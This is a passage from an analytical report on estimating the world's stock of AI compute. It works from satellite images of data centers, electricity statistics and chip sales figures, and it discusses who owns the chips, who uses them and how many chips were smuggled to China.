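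Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how far the method can go with fewer documents. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) analyzed the campus's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-story buildings. An image from August 2026 shows that two buildings in the northern zone share only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, while the buildings in the south have many more. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left that zone out of their estimate. Using the cooling model, they estimated 286 MW of IT power for the four finished buildings in the other two zones.

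Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to judge whether four buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have colored "ghosts", which indicates the blades were moving while the satellite took the picture. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation. For the fourth, the paper uses a local government notice from September 2026 about the building's completion and allows three more months for installing servers, which gives an estimated opening date of 22 December.

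The chip count is the weakest part of the estimate. Cottier and Bye inferred it from Huawei's sales over time, assuming four months between sale and use, and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly three-quarters of an H100's capacity. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 1.6 x 10^20 operations per second, or 1.6 times the threshold, but the lower end of the interval is well below the threshold.

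The site record also relies on an assumption that no image could support. Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development zone. The three running buildings would have about 107,000 H100e without that reduction, but only 53,000, barely above the threshold, if they were half full. Globaia's copy of the September records listed 117,000 H100e for the same campus, so two months of further work lowered the estimate by almost a third.

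Cottier and Bye checked their result against total production and found that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. That makes the figure plausible, but the check is weak because the chip types came from the same sales estimates. With B200s, the campus's 170 MW of running capacity would support about 205,000 H100e, so an analyst who knew the correct power but assumed the wrong chips could have been off by a factor of 2.5.

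### How much of the world's compute the records cover

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered an initial 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly 15% of the world's AI compute. By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Cooling and other overhead brought the total to 20.4 GW, almost twice New York City's peak electricity demand.

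Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46% on 3 December. The 13 sites added since September had raised it by only two percentage points, partly because the world's total was also growing.

The analysts estimate their coverage by dividing the compute at the sites they have recorded by a world total calculated from chip sales, so any error in the sales figures affects the estimate. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, because satellite images can't show how many sites the analysts have missed.

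The missing sites tend to be smaller. The Federation of American Scientists limited its work to data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings without any distinctive equipment. A cluster of Rubin chips can reach the 8-bit threshold with less than 20 MW, so as owners switch to these chips, more of the clusters over the threshold will be in buildings that are hard to recognize from above, though their owners would still have had to report them.

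### What images can't show

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, the lead researcher on *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show what is inside a building, but considers them valuable for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. Both positions are reasonable and fit the results at Omaha and Horinger. The table compares the main gaps with the reports that the 2023 order required.

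| What images don't show | What analysts use instead | What a cluster report would have stated |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | permits, company statements, the style of the building | the reporting company's name, though not necessarily whether it owned or only used the chips |
| Tenant | news of rental deals, or a guess | nothing, unless the tenant also reported |
| Network between machines | no general method; they count sites | one capacity figure per cluster, so the owner would have had to decide which machines were connected |
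| Type and number of chips | opening date and chip sales | total operations per second, without the chip type or the precision |
| Chips in standard Amazon buildings | permits and disclosures, where they exist | the same as for any other cluster |

A report under the order would have been least helpful in identifying who was using the machines. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, as the user of the Omaha campus but marks the entry as speculative, and rental agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. Officials would have learned from the report that the campus was Google's, but not which part of Google, or which customer, was using it.

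The report would have given the owner's figure for chips in place of an estimate. That would have removed most of the uncertainty at a site like Horinger if it had been in the United States. Officials would still have had to ask which numerical precision the owner had used.

The cooling model used to estimate capacity from satellite images doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans on the outside. Two such buildings with 20,000 Trainium3 chips each would reach the reporting threshold. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical for Amazon as chips produce more heat in the same space. In the meantime, a reporting duty would cover these buildings much better than satellite images do.

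Analysts also have trouble telling when a finished building starts operating. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, marked the first two halls at Fairwater in Wisconsin as complete in mid-January 2026, but Microsoft said it started them up in April. SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site in August to confirm that one of the halls was running. Thermal satellites may make this easier, since one that launched in March 2026 can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across. The order didn't require owners to report a start date either.

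Satellite images can show when an owner's report is wrong or too optimistic. In April 2025, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had planned to open the site by September 2025 but later moved the first phase to December 2026.

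BIS's proposed rule would have collected the same kind of plans, and officials could have used cheap satellite images to check whether the planned buildings existed. They could not have checked the chips this way, because no one can tell from the cooling on a roof whether the owner has installed 20,000 B200s or 15,000.

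## Estimating the stock from electricity use

Electricity statistics could give a national figure for the power used by AI without anyone having to find the sites first, because every running chip draws power and utilities meter most of it. The statistics cover electricity used within a country, even if a site's owner or user is based abroad.

### From terawatt-hours to operations per second

Official statistics usually give a year's electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh), each of which is a billion kilowatt-hours. Converting that figure into computing capacity takes five steps:

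average load = annual electricity ÷ 8,760 hours

AI IT power in use = average load × AI share ÷ PUE

installed AI IT power = AI IT power in use ÷ load factor

chips = installed AI IT power ÷ IT power per chip

OP/s = chips × peak OP/s per chip

The load factor is the average power that the equipment draws as a share of the most it could draw.

The main American source is a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and project growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. That makes about 302 TWh in 2026. If AI accounts for half of it and every AI chip is a B200, the calculation is as follows:

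- 302 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 34.5 GW of average load
- 34.5 GW × 50% ÷ 1.14 = 15.1 GW of AI IT power in use
- 15.1 GW ÷ 70% = 21.6 GW of installed AI IT power
- 21.6 GW ÷ 2,088 watts = 10.4 million chips
- 10.4 million × 5 x 10^15 = 5.2 x 10^22 OP/s, or about 26 million H100e

The result is close to the 23.8 million H100e in the earlier worked example, but the agreement means little because a different guess for the AI share would have changed the result by millions. The table changes one input at a time.

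| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Result (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual electricity | 302 TWh | 302–404 TWh | 26–35 |
| AI share, including cooling | 50% | 35–60% | 18–31 |
| PUE of AI facilities | 1.14 | 1.1–1.4 | 21–27 |
| Load factor | 70% | 50–80% | 23–37 |
| H100e per MW of IT power | 1,210 | 770–1,210 | 17–26 |

Setting every input to the end of its range that lowers the result gives 8 million H100e, and setting them all to the other end gives 61 million. Either case is very unlikely, but each of the AI share, the load factor and the chip mix alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7. The PUE matters least, provided that the analyst uses the figure for AI facilities. Using the 2024 average for all American data centers instead, which Smith and colleagues put at 1.45, would lower the result by a fifth.

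#### The share of the load that is AI

One electricity meter can cover both AI chips and ordinary servers for websites, email and storage, so Smith and colleagues model the split. In their central projection, AI servers use 55% of all data center electricity in 2030, not counting their share of cooling and networking. The share was much smaller in 2024, when the country had 4.2 million servers with AI chips. If each drew 950 watts, the 2024 average for servers with custom chips, they used about 35 TWh, or 18% of the total. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because servers with eight GPUs draw more power. An AI share of half for 2026, including cooling and networking, is a guess between the 2024 and 2030 figures.

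Estimating the AI share from how much people use AI doesn't help either. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, notes that estimates of the energy needed for one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method.

#### The load factor

Berkeley Lab and Epoch AI disagree about how heavily AI chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks use 60–80% of their power capacity. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab assume that training servers are busy 80% of the time, but that servers running finished models reach only 20% by 2030, because companies install enough of them to serve users at the busiest hour. In their model, an idle server draws 20% of its rated power.

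If a busy server draws its full rated power, those assumptions give a load factor of 84% for training and 36% for running models. With roughly 30% of AI power going to training in 2026, the average is about 50%. The same electricity would then imply 37 million H100e, compared with 26 million using Epoch AI's midpoint.

Neither side has much measured data. Berkeley Lab's previous report put the utilization of servers running trained models at 40%, and the lab lowered the estimate after several industry experts said it was far too high. Some experts also thought that idle servers might draw 50% of their rated power in commercial use, although a hardware architect at a chip company supported the original 20%.

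One of Berkeley Lab's scenarios isolates the effect by raising idle power to 30% of rated power and the utilization of servers running trained models to 30% by 2030, while leaving the installed equipment unchanged. Projected electricity use in 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh. An analyst who saw only the higher total would wrongly infer that there were a fifth more chips.

#### Growth during the year

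A year's electricity use reflects the average stock over that year, which in a fast-growing industry is well below the stock at the end of the year. The sites in Epoch AI's records had about 7.5 GW of IT power at the start of 2026 and 15.7 GW in late November, partly because Epoch AI added sites to its records. If national capacity had grown along the same path, the average for the year would have been about a quarter below the December level. The 26 million H100e in the example is therefore closer to a mid-2026 figure, and any count of sites compared with it needs to be for the same date.

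### Compute per megawatt

The last two steps of the conversion depend on which chips are installed, and electricity data never include that information. The table shows how much the type of chip affects the result, using Epoch AI's site estimates, several of which were taken from Globaia's copy.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | H20 | 169 | 31,900 | 189 |
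| Google, Papillion | older TPUs | 237 | 100,600 | 424 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Microsoft SAT14, first building | H100 | 19 | 13,000 | 683 |
| CoreWeave, Norway | B200 | 42 | 50,800 | 1,209 |
| Narvik, projected | Rubin-class | 92 | 265,000 | 2,880 |

The Norwegian site has 6.4 times as much compute per megawatt as Zhangbei because its chips are more efficient. Each of Zhangbei's 213,211 H20s accounts for about 790 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, and provides 0.15 H100e. A B200 accounts for about 2,090 watts and provides 2.5 H100e, so an H20 accounts for 38% as much power as a B200 but provides only 6% as much compute.

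If we assumed that Zhangbei runs B200s, we would estimate from its electricity use that the site has four times the 10^20 reporting threshold, but it is below the threshold. A separate conversion factor for Chinese sites wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Horinger has two and a half times as much compute per megawatt as Zhangbei.

The right factor also changes over time. The average across all the recorded sites rose from about 770 H100e per MW in January 2025 to 1,050 in September 2026. It rose faster at the largest sites. Epoch AI's trends for record sites, with compute doubling every seven months and power every ten, imply that compute per megawatt doubled about every 23 months. The national average is probably below 1,050, since the records include few older buildings, which tend to hold older chips. The range in the earlier table therefore runs from 770 to the B200's 1,210.

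A site's power gives a good upper limit on its computing capacity, although an electricity bill doesn't show peak OP/s per megawatt. With the chips on sale today, no site with 10 MW of IT power can reach the threshold of 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits, because even Nvidia's best case for Rubin needs about 14 MW.

### Where the American total comes from

Berkeley Lab's electricity total is based on shipment data, so it can't serve as an independent check on estimates from chip sales. Smith and colleagues start with the number of servers and AI chips that manufacturers shipped, according to the market research firms IDC and Omdia. They assume that an AI server lasts five years, multiply the surviving servers by an average power draw, and add power for storage, networking and cooling. Converting the resulting electricity back into chips returns the original shipment figures, with the errors of every intermediate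 step added.

The revisions between reports show this dependence. Berkeley Lab slightly lowered its estimates for past years without new meter readings, mainly because the market researchers had cut their figures for GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024, and because of the new assumptions about servers that run finished models.

The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes an annual review of world energy, estimated that American data centers used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, according to Canary Media, while Berkeley Lab's growth rate gives 234 TWh. Berkeley Lab excludes cryptocurrency mining, which may explain part of the gap if the Energy Institute counted it. The upper end of the electricity range in the table above, 404 TWh, applies Berkeley Lab's 29% growth to the Energy Institute's figure.

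Projections differ even among researchers who use similar methods. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in early 2025 that American data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, but their central estimate is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. They attribute the difference to assumptions about future shipments.

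### Official energy data in late 2026

The main official sources have very different scopes, and none of them reports chips.

| Source | Status, early December 2026 | Scope | Total or list of sites | Separates AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab report | published June 2026 | US data centers, without cryptocurrency mining | national total | yes, by modeling |
| Data center survey by the Energy Information Administration | proposed, open for comment | US data centers of at least 1 MW | totals only | unclear |
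| Utilities' sales to computing customers | required by a new law | US electricity sold by utilities | totals | no |
| Federal large-load roster | approved | customers of at least 50 MW | list of customers | no |
| EU reporting scheme | in force since 2024 | data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power | totals by country; the database holds sites | no |
| IEA estimates | updated periodically | world and major regions | totals | yes, by modeling |

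#### The American survey

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, is preparing what would be the first direct measurement, and began pilot surveys in March 2026. The pilots used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA press release, 2026). The agency identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and asked each for the energy use of at least one data center. Participation was voluntary, according to a letter from EIA (2026) to Senator Elizabeth Warren. On the day the pilots launched, Warren's office (2026) wrote to the agency asking for a mandatory annual survey. EIA's administrator replied that the agency planned to make reporting compulsory, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*.

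EIA proposed the national version on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that Form EIA-872 would go to every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend about 8.7 hours each, or 12,200 hours in total, which is more than twice the 5,000 hours that BIS estimated for its cluster reports. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey during 2027 to collect data for 2026. Despite the administrator's letter, it is unclear from the notice whether companies would have to answer.

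The definition of a facility includes separate buildings and clearly marked areas that hold servers, along with their cooling and backup power, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

One megawatt of B200s is about 1,200 H100e, or a fortieth of the 10^20 threshold. The survey would therefore cover nearly all of the small sites that cluster reports would have missed. But it would measure their electricity use, and EIA has not published its questions. The pilots included questions about servers, so a question that separates AI servers from others is at least possible. Without one, EIA would replace a modeled total with a measured one, but analysts would still have to guess the AI share. That is the strongest argument for the mandatory framework with detailed breakdowns that ARI wanted from Congress.

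EIA would publish only aggregates. It would collect the answers under a 2018 law that protects confidential statistical information and generally limits its use to statistics. Officials who enforce export controls could use the published totals, but they couldn't look up who runs a particular site.

#### Utility records and registers

Utilities will provide a second source of data. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Most of the act's data center provisions are about who pays for the grid, but it also requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026) describes this requirement in the Senate version. 商傳媒 reported that EIA must add computing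 loads to Form 861, its existing annual survey of utilities.

Utilities already file this form, so the new figures should be cheap to collect and hard to avoid reporting. But they will probably be poor evidence about AI, because the law covers cryptocurrency mines as well as AI data centers, and a utility can't see what its customers' machines are calculating.

Sales records also miss power that a data center generates for itself, as Colossus 1 does with gas turbines. A study by the research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centers would generate their own power, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. EIA's facility survey should capture more of this power if it asks about on-site generation, and the pilots' questions on energy sources suggest it will.

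The roster is the only American source in the table that lists individual customers. According to 商傳媒, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more. The requirement appears to apply within PJM, which operates the grid for much of the eastern United States, including Northern Virginia and its data centers.

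At a PUE of 1.2, a facility that draws 50 MW has about 42 MW of IT power, almost exactly what a cluster of B200s needs to reach the 10^20 threshold. For B200s, the roster would therefore list much the same sites as BIS's rule at 8-bit precision. For H100s, it would also list sites well below the threshold, and it would miss a Rubin cluster at the threshold.

If the power figure on such a list is the size of the grid connection, the site may use far less. Smith and colleagues report an estimate that data centers use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, because operators reserve capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Suppose a site with a 50 MW connection draws 25 MW on average, with a load factor of 70% and a PUE of 1.2. Its installed IT power is then about 30 MW. With B200s, that is 36,000 H100e, which is below the line. Dividing the listed 50 MW by the PUE would put the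 site right at the line.

Planned sites complicate the estimate further because developers sometimes ask several utilities for power for one project. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires customers who want a connection of 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes how other states have used pricing rules, known as large-load tariffs, to discourage projects that may never be built. These rules help utilities plan, but tariffs don't produce a public list of sites.

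In October 2026, the Department of Energy also called for better tracking, telling FERC that PJM should be able to follow whether each project "enters into service ... or is delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The tracking is meant to ensure that the right customers pay for new power plants, but it would also distinguish working capacity from planned capacity.

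#### Europe and the IEA

The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report every year to a European database, under its 2023 energy efficiency directive and a more detailed 2024 regulation. They report their installed IT power, total energy use and IT energy use, so officials can calculate each site's PUE instead of assuming one. Officials can also estimate load factors with less uncertainty, because they have both the installed power and the energy actually used. The published figures are aggregated by country.

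Reports under the scheme don't include how much of the IT power goes to AI chips or which chips they are, so total IT power would be a poor guide to AI capacity in a country with many ordinary data centers. But for a site that holds only AI chips, an official with access to the database would just need the chip type to estimate peak OP/s, and the estimate would be more reliable than one from a satellite image.

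The IEA's figures are useful mainly for comparing regions. According to Voltgrid News, the IEA projects that data centers worldwide will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, roughly double the current level. The figures are modeled, like Berkeley Lab's total, and depend heavily on assumptions about chip shipments.

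## Estimating the stock from chip sales

Berkeley Lab's electricity total starts from the number of servers that manufacturers shipped, so an analyst could skip the electricity and count the chips directly. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese firm, trails them. Most of these companies don't publish how many chips they sell, but their financial reports contain enough information to estimate the number. Epoch AI combines those reports with press coverage and analysts' estimates in an open database of chip sales, which is the main public source for a world total.

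### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, without a full breakdown by chip. Epoch AI turns the revenue into compute in three steps:

revenue from a chip type = computing revenue × hardware share × that type's share of sales

number of chips = revenue from the chip type ÷ average price

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's dense 8-bit peak ÷ the H100's)

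The stock is the sum over all quarters since the start of 2022. The sales shares come mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and the prices come from journalists and analysts.

The third quarter of 2024 is a good example because Nvidia was selling few types of chip. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing in the year to January 2025, an average of $25.6 billion a quarter, and July to September fell near the middle of that year. Epoch AI treats 95–99% of this revenue as hardware and attributes about 13% to the H20, the slowed-down chip for China. It puts average 2024 prices at about $12,200 for an H20 and $28,200 for an H100 or H200 (an H100 with more memory).

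- $25.6 billion × 97% = $24.8 billion of hardware
- $24.8 billion × 13% = $3.2 billion of H20s, and $3.2 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 264,000 chips
- $21.6 billion for the rest ÷ $28,200 ≈ 766,000 H100s and H200s
- 766,000 + (264,000 × 0.15) ≈ 806,000 H100e

The full model, which allows for growth during the year, gives 791,000 H100s and H200s and 274,000 H20s, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. Together they amount to 832,000 H100e, 3% more than the short version. The H20s brought in 13% of the revenue but 5% of the compute, so an analyst who divided all the revenue by the price of an H100 would have overstated the total compute.

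The estimate depends most on the price. Epoch AI's range for an H100 or H200 in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, and using the higher price instead of the lower one reduces the estimated number of those chips from 864,000 to 675,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100-generation chips and 3 million B200-generation chips, not counting China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100e, Huang's figures total about 8% more than the estimates. That is a small error for a method that relies on reported prices, though his numbers are obviously rounded.

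### Companies that publish less

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so analysts start from Broadcom's revenue instead. Broadcom is a chip company that handles the TPUs' physical design and manufacturing orders and sells the chips to Google. It earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Custom processors brought in about 65% of Broadcom's AI chip revenue in 2025, and the bank HSBC expected Google to account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood chip, the seventh TPU generation, which counts as 2.3 H100e.

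- $16.7 billion × 65% × 78% ≈ $8.5 billion for TPUs
- $8.5 billion ÷ $12,000 ≈ 710,000 chips
- 710,000 × 2.3 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s (H100e) and double the compute of the quarter before. The average of 2.5 H100e per chip is more than an Ironwood provides, so Broadcom had probably begun shipping a newer generation as well.

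Analysts estimate the TPU price by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory and assembly, then applying Broadcom's likely profit margin. This gives between $9,800 and $14,700 for an Ironwood, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At that price, the same revenue would imply about 50% more chips than at the midpoint of the range.

Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon, made in January 2026, was far too high at 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI had identified about a million at two large sites and assumed there were many more elsewhere. In February, Amazon said it had received just over 1.4 million, and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate by about 0.7 million H100e. It had already raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36% in January, after experts said that Google switches between generations faster than the model assumed. The estimated number of TPUs barely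 changed, but more of them were from newer, more powerful generations.

There is no usable revenue figure for Huawei, and analysts disagree widely about how many chips it makes. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. The investment firm Bernstein's figure of 700,000 is close to SemiAnalysis's, but Bernstein assumed equal numbers of the 910B and the 910C. SemiAnalysis assumed mostly 910Cs, which are more than twice as powerful, so its total is about 560,000 H100e, compared with Bernstein's 390,000.

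### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gives a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold. The chips alone would draw over 10 GW at their rated power, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Later totals must be calculated from percentages.

| Date of the stock | World total (million H100e) | Basis |
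|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | more than 15 | published total, with Nvidia's revenue up to October |
| End of 2025 | about 20 | Google's 5 million H100e were roughly a quarter |
| September 2026 | about 32 | 13.9 million H100e at recorded sites were 44% |
| Early December 2026 | about 36 | 15.7 GW at recorded sites, at 1,050 H100e per MW, was 46% |

The growth rate gives a higher figure for 2026 than the table does. Epoch AI found in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have become 38 million by September and 48 million by December. The gap equals two to four months of growth, roughly the time it takes to install new chips. If installation time explains the gap, about 48 million H100e had been sold by early December and about 36 million were running.

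Growth in sales has also slowed. The January and October analyses use different measures, so their doubling times aren't directly comparable. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the January analysis, estimates that the total stock has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months (six to eight). The October analysis covers the compute sold in each quarter. Epoch AI found that these quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If they keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will settle at the same rate, so nine months is the better figure for projections. Sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips, none of which had been booked by July 2026, could speed growth up again.

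The split among chip designers at the end of 2025 was approximately as follows.

| Designer | Stock (million H100e) | Share of 20 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over 12 | over 60% | Epoch AI's share from January 2026 |
| Google | almost 4 | about 20% | Epoch AI, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million |
| Amazon | about 1 | about 5% | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, plus older types |
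| Huawei | 0.6–0.7 | 3–4% | Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis' counts for 2025, plus about 0.2 million for 2024 |
| AMD | at most 2.4 | at most 12% | what remains, including Cambricon |

The AMD row is only an upper limit. AMD sold about 169,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2024, a fifth of Nvidia's total for that quarter.

All of these totals measure peak arithmetic, which is a poor guide to how well a chip runs trained models. Running them often depends more on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times.

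### Who owns the chips

The next step is to divide the sales among buyers. Nvidia says its largest cloud and internet customers account for roughly half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts estimate how much each of them buys. Epoch AI checks these estimates against each company's capital spending. For example, Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue was about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13%.

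Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's stock from its power capacity. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU, and it reported its capacity in megawatts throughout 2025. From these figures and Nvidia's sales mix, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips it hadn't installed yet. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. This is one of the few checks in the dataset that doesn't depend on chip prices.

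Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone had around 5 million H100e. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the four largest American owners, and their share had been falling. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

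### Who uses them

Chip ownership doesn't reliably show who trains the leading models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
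| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own disclosures of electrical power, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because neither parent company reveals how it divides its chips among AI research, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

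The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 30% of the world's stock. Much of the rest runs other companies' models, or the systems that choose posts and advertisements at Meta and Google. A national total estimated from chip sales therefore includes a lot of compute that no leading developer uses and that may not be meant for training large models.

### How far the totals could be off

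Cumulative chip sales overstate working capacity because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, before the final owner has received and installed the machines. CoreWeave took about a quarter to get purchased hardware running in early 2025, and about five weeks by the end of the year. Because the stock is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, around 21% of all chips ever sold were sold in the last three months. A one-quarter lag therefore leaves about 21% of chips uninstalled, which makes total sales about 27% higher than running capacity. A five-week lag leaves about 9% uninstalled.

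Estimates based on sales leave out unsold chips, which lowers the total but matters less to a count of working machines. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, and Epoch AI doesn't count it.

The sales database does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped. The upper limit given earlier for scrapped Nvidia chips, just under one million H100e, is about 3% of the estimated 36 million, so the omission is reasonable for now. It will matter more when the much larger numbers of chips bought in 2024 and 2025 start to wear out.

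The database also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI says the two companies produce far fewer such chips than Google and Amazon do.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for a single chip type in a single quarter mostly run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Some of these errors cancel in the world total, but errors in Nvidia's average price cancel less because they affect most of the stock at once.

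### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved some there. Nvidia's sales already include those chips, so smuggling doesn't change the world total, but the chips are recorded in the wrong country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate, which is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

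The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e went missing or to smugglers in 2024 and 2025. Half of that comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI discounted the allegations case by case, since some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, which gives 530,000 H100e. Without the discounts, the result would have been 1.1 million.

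The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, about 200 to 12,000. Because buyers can also arrange deliveries privately, Epoch AI then added a share for chips that bypass dealers and got an estimate of 700,000 H100e.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, had used a similar approach for 2024 (CNAS 2025). It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server listings had an average stock of about 1,200 GPUs and single-card listings about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s for sale that December. CNAS considered these listings unreliable, and its final estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

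A third estimate, from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, was 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its agreement with Epoch AI's figure is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the analyst projected the CNAS estimate forward and Epoch AI modeled its dealer calculation on the same CNAS work.

Epoch AI also seems to have set its lower bound too high. It averaged random draws from the two calculations, which narrows the interval, even though some of the same chips probably appear in both. The diversion calculation's own lower bound of 180,000 seems a safer minimum while courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

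Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would correspond to about 130,000 to 180,000 H100e if all of it was restricted AI hardware. This route alone could account for a fifth to a quarter of the central estimate.

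### From a world total to a national one

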